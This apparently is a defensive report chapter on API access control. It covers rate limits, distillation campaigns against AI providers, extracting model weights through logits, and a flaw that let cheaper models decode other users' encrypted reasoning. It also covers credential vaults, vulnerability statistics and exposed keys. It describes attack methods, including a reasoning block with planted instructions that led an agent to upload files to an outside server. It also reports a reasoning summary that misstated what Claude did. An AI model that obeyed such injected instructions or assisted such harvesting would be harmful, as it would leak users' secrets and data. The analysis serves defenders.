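Many APIs use a token bucket to limit requests. The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. Each key has a bucket that holds up to b permits, and every request uses one. The server adds r permits per second until the bucket is full, and it refuses requests while the bucket is empty. A caller who starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most this many requests in t seconds:

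b + rt

The capacity b allows short bursts, such as when a customer opens a page that sends several requests at once. The refill rate r limits the total over longer periods. With b = 20 and r = 1 per second, a client can make up to 20 + 3,600 = 3,620 requests in an hour with one key.

By the same formula, a thief could make 920 requests with a stolen credential that expires after 15 minutes, but about 7.8 million with a key that nobody cancels for 90 days.

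The limit applies to each key, so 1,000 accounts with one key each can make 3.62 million requests in an hour. Suppose the shop uses six-digit order numbers and lacks object-level authorization. One account would need almost 12 days to try all one million numbers, while 1,000 accounts could do it in about 16 minutes.

It is usually better for the shop to make accounts harder to obtain and to count related accounts together than to lower the limit, because honest customers would notice a lower limit long before someone with 1,000 accounts did. Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain. If a fraudulent account costs $1 to set up, 25,000 of them cost $25,000. If requiring a verified company and payment method raises the cost to $50 per account, they cost $1.25 million.

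### Mass copying of model outputs

AI companies face this problem on a large scale because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prohibit competitors from distilling their models without permission.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Taiwanese news article *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused people linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June 2026. OpenAI detected a campaign against its own models in July, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson,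 2026) gives figures for two days of it.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or prompts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax against Anthropic | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| People linked to Alibaba against Anthropic, 45 days | about 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

The accounts in the 45-day campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day. The token bucket in the example would have allowed each account more than 86,000 a day. Ordinary customers could not have tolerated a rate limit low enough to stop the campaign.

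The accounts came largely from commercial proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Detection therefore requires comparing accounts. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. The shop could look for similar signs, such as many new customers who pay with the same card and ask about consecutive orders.

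These signs can also have innocent causes. Students on one course may send nearly identical prompts from one university network, so a company should investigate a match before banning anyone.

A single provider sees only part of a distillation campaign. A September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describes Chinese campaigns in which companies spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch routes automatically when one closes. Some resellers remove details that identify the original customer. Anthropic and OpenAI share information about such campaigns with other developers.

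Even a perfect identity check admits any customer the provider is willing to serve, and providers differ on whom they serve. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which US export rules permit, according to the same 台灣產經新聞網 article.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging who was behind a campaign. Anthropic says it matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published the underlying data. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot, and Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence. The numbers of accounts and requests are probably more reliable than the attributions, because a provider can count them directly.

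### What ordinary replies revealed in 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted parts of commercial models using only their public APIs. This took far fewer replies than the millions needed to copy a model's behaviour.

Some APIs have returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and have let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Developers had good uses for both features, but together they let a caller work out the model's score for every token in its vocabulary.

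The scores reveal part of the model's structure. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token. If the list has 1,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. Someone with enough sets of scores can count those ways and so learn the length of the list, which providers often keep secret. They can also recover the matrix from the same data, up to a change of coordinates.

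The researchers recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the length of the internal list in the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. The matrix is only one layer of a model, so it was not enough to run a copy. After the researchers told OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their APIs to make the scores harder to reconstruct. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but the same kind of problem can recur, because each of the two features was reasonable alone and reviewers who examined them separately would have approved both.

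### Encrypted reasoning without an owner

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers hide most of it. Competitors want this reasoning because it shows how a model reached its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in a test by Anthropic, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

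A model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. The large providers encrypt this reasoning and send it to the customer's program instead of storing it themselves. The program can't read it but returns it with the next message. The encryption includes an authentication code, so the provider can detect if someone has altered the encrypted reasoning.

The design had a serious fault because the servers did not check whose block they were given. A valid code showed only that the provider had made the block and that nobody had changed it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted blocks from a different conversation or a different user. Anthropic and Google also accepted blocks from a different model in most of the combinations tested. Each provider seemed to use a single key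 for all its blocks. This is the same mistake as an order lookup that checks the partner's key and then returns anyone's order.

Because of this fault, the reasoning was only as safe as the most compliant model that could read it. Developers had trained their best models not to reveal their reasoning, but a cheaper model from the same provider could often read the same blocks and was easier to persuade. The cheaper model became a confused deputy, using its right to read every block on behalf of whoever supplied one. The researchers estimated that it could have decoded 10,000 blocks for about $720. Some limits already existed. For example, only Claude Fable 5 could use Fable 5's reasoning, and OpenAI's older models could not use reasoning from its newest ones.

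The fault also exposed customers' secrets. Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can study or repeat it. The researchers collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They then used a language model to search the text for private information, and counted 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Much of the personal information came from benchmark runs, which use invented people.

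A leak appeared in 0.3% of the blocks, but a long session has many blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions had at least one leak. Some developers had tried to remove the secrets by asking an agent to clean up the session before publication. The model often listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to delete, so the published session had clean visible text but still contained the list in an encrypted block. In real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 private items found did not appear in the visible conversation.

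The decoded text may contain errors, because the researchers had no original to compare it with. On 120 programming problems, though, it usually had about as many tokens as the provider had billed for the reasoning. The sample also contains only records that people chose to publish, and private logs probably contain more secrets.

Someone could also plant instructions in a block. In one test, researchers added such a block to a published record of an agent's research, and the agent that continued the work uploaded a file to an outside server after every change. A filter that reads only visible text would have missed the instruction.

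### The providers' response

The cryptographer Matthew Green had found in May 2026 that providers accepted blocks outside their original context, and wrote about it as a weekend hobby project (Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). By Green's account, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. But all of them acknowledged Panfilov and colleagues' report of a working attack, and by August the researchers could no longer repeat their results.

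Others had already used the fault. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and recovered it in another. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that they "did not break our encryption". That is true, but stronger encryption would not have stopped them because they didn't need to break it. OpenAI fixed the fault that allowed reuse across conversations, banned the accounts and tightened its checks on new accounts.

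Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block to its context. In the simplest version, the provider adds the user's identifier to the data that the authentication code covers. The server then rejects any returned block whose identifier differs from the caller's, and it does not have to store anything to do this.

To tie a block to its place in a conversation as well, the researchers suggest a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes:

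τₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here H is the hash function, τₙ is reasoning block n, ‖ joins values, and the salts are extra values that make the hash harder to predict. The provider attaches the hash to the next block. Moving a block to another account or conversation changes one of the inputs, so the hash no longer matches.

| Measure | Stops | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the block to a user | Strangers who decode blocks from published records | Users who decode reasoning from their own requests |
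| Tie it to the session and the previous block | Reuse of a single block in a new conversation | Replay of a whole conversation in order |
| Tie it to a model version | Decoding by a weaker model | Requests that persuade the original model to reveal it |
| Keep the reasoning on the provider's server | Any reuse of blocks outside the provider | Requests that persuade the model, plus the cost of storage |

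Binding with a strict chain would also stop customers from starting two conversations from the same point, removing old messages from a long one or switching to a cheaper model halfway through. The proposal therefore allows a chain to branch and lets providers drop old blocks while keeping the order of the rest. The proposal can't protect blocks that people have already published. For those, the provider has to retire the old encryption key, and customers then can't resume old conversations unless the provider reissues their blocks.

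Even with perfect binding, the model has to read its earlier reasoning and may repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also recommend training models to refuse requests to repeat that reasoning, and they warn users never to assume that secrets in an encrypted block are safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted several forms of binding. Anthropic's older models can't read the reasoning of its newer ones, and only the organisation whose request produced Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning can use it. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit earlier parts of the conversations they send to two of Anthropic's strongest models. When a caller edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

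Both companies report large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distillers harvested around 90% to 99% less data. In an OpenAI test, attacks to extract protected reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from binding, because both companies also filter requests or replies. OpenAI's result also depends on which attacks it tested, and Anthropic's can't include harvesting that it failed to notice.

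Anthropic's filter reportedly blocks less than 0.1% of requests by mistake. For a customer who sends a million legitimate requests a day, that could mean up to 1,000 refusals. Since September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by filters this accurate, so that repeated attempts cost an attacker money. Honest customers are also charged for requests blocked by mistake. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers.

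These measures do not stop distillation, because the visible answers are also useful training data. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to guess the missing reasoning from answers and summaries. A small model trained on the guesses scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, while one trained on the answers alone scored 68.4%.

Hidden reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent starts to go wrong. Summaries are an imperfect substitute. Panfilov and colleagues found a case in which Claude recalled the answer to a competition problem before doing any work, but the summary described an ordinary calculation. They suggest that providers could stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which competitors have less reason to copy.

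### Keeping keys away from the model

Secrets appeared in those reasoning blocks because a model had seen them. The support assistant might need a key for a courier's tracking service. If a programmer puts the key in the assistant's instructions, a customer may persuade the model to repeat it, and copies will collect in conversation histories and logs.

A credential vault prevents the model from accessing the key. The agent names a connection, such as "courier", and writes the request without a key. A separate program adds the key after the request has left the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to the courier's address.

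Kenney and colleagues tested a vault of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, which is made by the company they work for, on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments in the isolated environment where the product's agents run code, one using a connection to GitHub and the other a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it.

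Some probes looked for the key where programs usually keep one, including environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), 12 common file locations and the outgoing request as the code could see it. Others sent requests to websites that send back whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's API, which should never get a GitHub key. Two more tried the internal addresses where cloud platforms issue short-lived credentials, because an agent that could reach them would not need the vault.

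All 16 probes the researchers evaluated gave the expected security result. GitHub accepted a request from code that held no key, so the vault must have added the key. The researchers did not find the key in any of the places they searched or in replies from other websites. OpenAI's API rejected the requests because they carried no credentials, and the internal cloud addresses did not respond.

The FRED connection didn't work because FRED expects the key as part of the web address, but the vault had put it in a header, a separate field of the request. Nothing leaked, and the researchers report the failure as a sign that a vault can store a key safely and still use it wrongly. The failure also weakens the FRED half of the study, because nothing confirmed that a FRED key had reached its destination. The key's absence elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that the vault was holding it back. The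 GitHub experiment is more convincing because the key was shown to work in the right place.

Sixteen chosen probes can't establish a failure rate. Even if they had been independent random attacks, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 17%. The researchers did not test redirects, where an approved website forwards a request to another one, or examine how the vault stores keys and separates different customers' keys. They also did not test an agent under prompt injection, which they call the most valuable next experiment.

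A vault also doesn't change what a key permits. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats from 1 to 25 by multiplying their own ratings of likelihood and harm. With the vault, the score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. An injected instruction can't make the support assistant reveal the courier's key, but it may make the assistant cancel a delivery if the key permits that.

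### Release to vetted customers only

A company can also use a restricted release, in which it offers a model or feature only to customers it has checked and approved, usually under a contract that limits how they may use it. The shop might offer address changes to five partners before offering them to everyone. An AI company might do the same with a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities.

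The main argument for limiting access to approved customers is that it stops attackers from opening many accounts, which is their easiest way around a rate limit. With the token bucket above, 50 approved customers with one key each can make at most 181,000 requests between them in an hour. Customers also have more to lose by breaking the rules, because a banned company can't return within hours under a new name. The developer can read a larger share of the logs and correct problems while few people are affected. If the model can find vulnerabilities, defenders can use it to fix their software before attackers have it, though this head start lasts only until another developer releases a similar model.

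A general release gives anyone who wants to copy a model immediate access to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Vetting is an access control that people can get past by deception. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came in through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. An approved customer can also resell its access, or a thief can steal its credentials and get a product with fewer competing users and perhaps weaker filters. The company therefore needs the same authorization checks, limits and logs for approved customers as for anyone else.

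Restricted release also excludes people who would use the product well. Large companies can pass a review more easily than small ones, so they get the benefits earlier. Independent researchers may have no access at all, and they were the ones who reported the fault in encrypted reasoning. Green worked on it for a weekend, and Panfilov and colleagues needed only ordinary API access and about $30,000 in credits. If only a few dozen approved companies had been able to use these models, the fault might have gone unreported for longer.

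A separate route for researchers reduces this problem. OpenAI approved Green as a "cyber researcher" during the project. Such a route has to admit people without a large employer and still keep out impostors, which is difficult when research programmes are among the most abused. The case for a restricted release is therefore strongest when misuse would do harm that the company can't reverse, and when the company sets a date or a test result that will end the restriction. The shop, for example, could open address changes to all partners once a test shows that the server presents every new address to the customer and waits for her to confirm it.

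## What public vulnerability records show

Public records show how many flaws people disclose in working software, how serious those flaws are, and how soon vendors fix them and attackers exploit them. The broadest study of these records is the November 2026 review by Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at NIST.

### How the study works

The researchers collected about 53,000 papers, company reports, news articles and forum posts, many of them about AI systems that find, confirm or fix flaws. AI agents read the most relevant ones. For each result they recorded how much the system did without human help, how often it was right, who could use it, and how strong the evidence was. Evidence is weakest if only the developer reported the result, stronger if the developer gave details that others can check, and strongest if an independent party confirmed it. Results on benchmarks and planted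 flaws count only as supporting evidence.

Two of the authors checked the agents' grading. They first graded 16 groups of results themselves and agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in 10 of them. They then wrote fuller rules and had the agents grade everything again. This time they agreed in 15 of the 16, but they were reviewing the agents' answers, which tends to raise agreement.

The researchers also analysed 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, along with other databases that give the dates of fixes, public attack code and known attacks. Comparing these records with the results on AI systems shows what changed as the systems improved, but timing alone can't prove that AI caused the changes.

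### What AI scanners found in real software

The best systems now find flaws without human help, with about the same precision as human experts. The study usually assumes that the experts' precision is about 90%.

| System | Date | Share of reports confirmed | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, a commercial agent | June 2025 | 72% of 886 | Organisations that received the reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty site |
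| An agent for Android apps | August 2025 | 97% | The agent itself |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | May 2026 | 96% | A security firm |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 | Independent firms |
| An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro | October 2026 | 94.5% | The researchers who ran it |

Some rows are more reliable than others. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before sending them, so the agent's own precision was probably below 72%. The result for Mythos Preview is the most impressive, because experts and fuzzers had examined some of the code for years.

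These figures are far better than those of Li, Jiang and colleagues, who classified about 92% of the warnings from their tools as false. The table covers the best published systems, run by people who knew how to use them, whereas maintainers of open-source projects get reports from everyone. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only about 5% of the reports in 2025 were valid, while the developers of the encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97% of the reports they assessed. By October 2026, however, curl's maintainer described a high volume of good reports.

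None of these figures measures recall, and there is less evidence on repairs. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners, withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes. But a fix that is never withdrawn can still be incomplete, and in the AI Cyber Challenge, experts rejected many patches that had passed every automatic check.

### How long restricted release delayed others

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's access controls. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 turned browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

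On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models took about 8 months to match the scores of closed ones. Lbath and colleagues also measured how long it took for someone to document similar results on real software. The table gives this delay for each level of precision, counted from when the first system of any kind found flaws at that level without human help.

| Precision | First system open to the public | First open-weight system |
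|---|---|---|
| Most reports correct | 5 months | 10 months |
| As precise as an expert | 9 months | 14 months |

The true delays are probably shorter, since a model can have an ability for months before anyone documents it. The estimates also depend on a few early reports. Without the earliest source at either end, the nine-month delay could be anything from a week to almost ten months. By November 2026, though, nobody had shown a publicly available system that matched Mythos Preview's precision on heavily audited code. Restricted release seems to have given defenders between several months and a little over a year of extra time.

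### More records and more severe flaws

The number of CVE records published in the first ten months of the year rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. The monthly count almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records of every type of flaw increased, but six of the organisations that issue them accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

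Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold, although they had grown faster than vendors' records since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far.

The share of flaws rated critical or high, meaning at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. AI may explain only part of the increase. Among a fixed set of issuers, the share had already risen from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, and records that credit an AI system were about as severe as other records from the same issuers.

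Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared in public vulnerability records 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase reflects a rise in records overall, but old flaws also became a larger share. Outside the Linux kernel, the researchers could date only 2% to 3% of flaws, so the result covers a small part of all software. The result is still a good reason to scan old code that has never caused trouble.

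In 2025, 268 vulnerability records credited an AI system with finding the flaw. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, but this accounts for less than 5% of the total increase in records. Most records don't name the tool that found the flaw, so the true share must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

More records can also mean that more people are looking. The records credited 10,326 different finders in January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams who had never been credited before. If twice as many people search the code, they will probably find more flaws even if it has become safer.

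The study doesn't separate AI products from other software either. A company that stops a prompt injection on its own servers may never publish a CVE record for it. The figures are therefore most relevant to the support assistant's ordinary components, such as the PDF library.

### Firms with and without early access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had a strong AI model with firms that could not get it, to isolate the model's effect. The first group was 13 large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

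Before April 2026, the US firms each disclosed an average of 29 flaws per month. Afterwards they disclosed about 36 more than they would have if their numbers had changed at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. The same comparison for a year earlier showed no effect. The number of flaws that the US firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month, which is the most direct sign that the model helped.

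The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40% and less certain. That comparison had to end in May, before the effect peaked, because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. They also had other AI tools, so the study measures what Mythos Preview added to those tools.

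The number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing authorization checks, also roughly doubled, so the increase was not limited to the memory errors that AI finds most easily. Benchmarks mostly leave out flaws of this type, and the support assistant's order lookup has one. The increase is therefore encouraging for AI scanning of such code.

Outside researchers could not use the model, and many seem to have moved to other firms' software. After the 13 firms got the model, researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. Relative to the same group, their reports on other software from outside China rose to about 2.5 times the earlier level. Part of the fall in reports on the 13 firms' code may continue an earlier trend.

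### Fixes and attacks take about as long as before

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that vendors' yearly median time to release a fix ranged from 96 to 119 days between 2016 and 2026. The latest quarter had the highest median, 148 days, but it included only 28 fixed cases, so this could be chance.

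None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample can't show how long reports from AI systems take to get fixed. Chrome's bug tracker gives some indication. In 2026, the median time to fix was 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system. Mosk found no slowdown at the firms with early access, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

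There could still be a backlog that public records don't show. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws within about a month, and most were still undisclosed at that point. Mosk estimates that the 13 firms together disclosed only about 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have.

Attacks have not become noticeably faster either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Each year since 2022, CISA has taken a median of 2 to 5 days to add a flaw after its CVE record appeared, counting only flaws it added within 90 days. Attackers were already fast before AI could find flaws in real software. According to the security company Mandiant, the first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the fix in 2018 and 2019, and 5 days after it in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates that the first attack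 came an average of 7 days before the fix.

Laboratory results suggest that AI could make attacks faster still. Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browsers within hours by studying published fixes. Lbath and colleagues suggest that this does not show up in the records because defenders may be keeping up with the extra flaws, or because attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the lists capture.

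The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers much. Attackers had used 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share can fall without attackers using fewer flaws. It halves, for example, if they use 7 of 500 disclosed flaws one month and 7 of 1,000 the next. Mosk found no significant change in the number of flaws used, but a moderate rise or fall might not have shown up in the data.

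A fix also protects only those who install it. Verizon reports that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

### Fixing one's own code and reporting to others

After scanning their own code, Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each shipped many times more fixes than before. People who sent large numbers of reports to outside maintainers were much less successful. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes.

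| Programme | How reports reach the maintainers | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, a Google team | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, a fuzzing service for Linux | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
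| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Low rates for bulk reports are not new, since the syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023 and come from ordinary fuzzing. Owners who scan their own code can decide which flaws matter, know how the code should behave and can change it immediately. But an outside maintainer, often a volunteer, first has to work out whether a stranger's report is real.

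The programmes are not strictly comparable, because they searched different software, their reports differed in accuracy and severity, and they covered different periods. A report sent the day before a cumulative count will almost certainly be counted as unfixed, so a programme with many recent reports will look worse than an older one. Anthropic's fix rates of 25% and 5% therefore don't prove that review by a security firm makes a fix five times as likely. The vendors that scanned their own code counted only the fixes they shipped, so they have no comparable percentage.

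Even so, the evidence favours scanning before release, when the people who wrote the code can still change it without asking customers to update, but the company needs enough time to make the fixes. Suppose a scan of the support assistant produces 200 reports, of which 180 are real, and the shop's developers can fix 15 a week. Fixing them all would take 12 weeks, so the shop should fix the most dangerous flaws first or postpone features that depend on the rest.

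If the scan finds a flaw in the PDF library, the shop has to rely on the library's maintainer to fix it. Lbath and colleagues advise finders to confirm each flaw before reporting it and to include a proposed fix. Until the maintainer releases the fix, the shop can run the library in isolation or stop accepting PDFs.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

There may be little time to fix a flaw if several people find it. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Two critical flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the flaws were in the software that runs PHP programs, so a website was exposed even if its own code was secure.

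Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but they seemed impossible to exploit and remained unfixed. The security company Calif later developed working attacks with the help of AI. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that Calif found the flaws in August through Patch the Planet, and that OpenAI, the security company Wiz and another organisation later verified them. The Hacker News credits Wiz, Calif and OpenAI with finding and reporting the flaws. Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks.

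The companies tried to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready. The dates below come from The Hacker News, Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which gives data from a network of decoy servers.

| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | PHP's developers reserve the CVE numbers |
| 17 | First known attack attempts |
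| 20 | Details of the flaws leak |
| 21 | PHP's developers publish the fixes |
| 22 | Planned date for disclosing the flaws |
| 26 | CISA lists the flaws as known to be under attack |
| 28 | First successful attack on GreyNoise's decoy servers |

According to CISA's list, the first attack came five days after the CVE records, which is within the usual range, but the first attempts came four days before the records. The timing of attacks may therefore have changed even though the delay in CISA's data has stayed steady.

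By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attack attempts but only two successes, both from the same address. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports more serious harm, including 24 compromised firewalls. Whittaker nevertheless concludes that website owners largely escaped a wave of mass attacks. The fixes may be why so few attacks are known to have succeeded, so the low number doesn't show that the rush to install them was unnecessary.

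People who find a flaw usually give the vendor about 90 days to fix it before they publish it, assuming nobody else will find it in that time. An older estimate put the chance of rediscovery at about 5.7% a year, or about 0.7% in six weeks. One rediscovery can't establish a new rate, but Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more as people use AI to search the same basic software. Linux maintainers already ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public.

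A dependency scan could not have warned the shop about the PHP flaws before 21 October. The shop could prepare only by making sure it could install an urgent update quickly and by limiting what an intruder on the web server could reach.

### Grades for three protective measures

Lbath and colleagues also graded the evidence for 15 ways to defend software against AI-assisted attackers. They graded evidence as strong if it showed a confirmed improvement in security in real use, and as moderate if it showed some measured effect on real software. For both grades, the result had to come from someone other than a vendor of the defense. They graded everything else as weak.

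| Measure | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many more fixes, but did not measure how many flaws remained |
| Formal verification with AI | Weak | Anthropic reported no-crash proofs for 123 libraries |
| Access controls on AI models | Weak | Developers check users' identities, with no measured effect on misuse |

The only measure with strong evidence was the use of programming languages that prevent memory errors. On Android, such errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

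A weak grade means that good evidence is lacking, not that the measure has been shown to fail. Anthropic's proofs are valid for the programs they cover, but nobody has measured whether those programs are attacked less often. The grade for access controls covers who may use a powerful AI model, not the checks that stop one of the shop's customers from reading another's orders.

Identity checks on users of AI models are particularly hard to evaluate. A developer can count the people it turned away, but it can't tell how many of them then used an open-weight model for the same purpose.

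## Measurements of exposed keys and open servers

Public vulnerability records mostly leave out working keys on public web pages and AI servers that accept requests from anyone, though both are common failures of access control. Each case is usually one owner's mistake rather than a flaw in a shared product, so there is little reason to issue a CVE record. Researchers count these failures by searching websites, apps and internet addresses directly.

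### How researchers find working keys

Many providers give their keys a recognisable format. Secret keys for the payment company Stripe, for example, begin with "sk_live". A scanner searches for strings in such formats, then tests whether each one works by sending it to its provider in a harmless request. For Amazon's cloud service AWS, this request only looks up which account the key belongs to.

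Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, used this method on about 10 million websites. They scanned a September 2025 collection of home pages, including everything a browser receives when it loads each page. They found about 2 million possible keys for 14 services, of which 1,748 worked. The table shows some of the services.

| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share that worked | Sites with a working key |
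|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.1% | 272 |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | under 0.1% | 28 |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% | 4,693 |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% | 256 |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% | 322 |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% | 257 |

The overall success rate of 0.09% is a poor measure of the method, because nearly all the failures came from the scanner's pattern for GitHub keys. It matched any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, and such strings are common on web pages. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, 21% of the candidates worked. Many of the rest were probably real keys that their owners had already cancelled.

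The working keys appeared on 9,804 sites, but these exposures resulted from far fewer separate mistakes. One outside company's script accounts for 3,752 exposures, because many websites load that script with the same key in it.

Working keys vary widely in how much access they give. The 119 GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One key gave access to 3,496 repositories, while others gave access to none. Some owners replied that their keys were meant to be public and allowed only harmless actions, but several of these owners were wrong about what their keys allowed.

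The researchers used the keys only for these checks, so they could not tell whether anyone else had abused them. Finding that out would require the provider's or the owner's logs.

### Keys that the build adds

About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. Of these, 62% were in bundles, files that a build tool makes by combining many source files.

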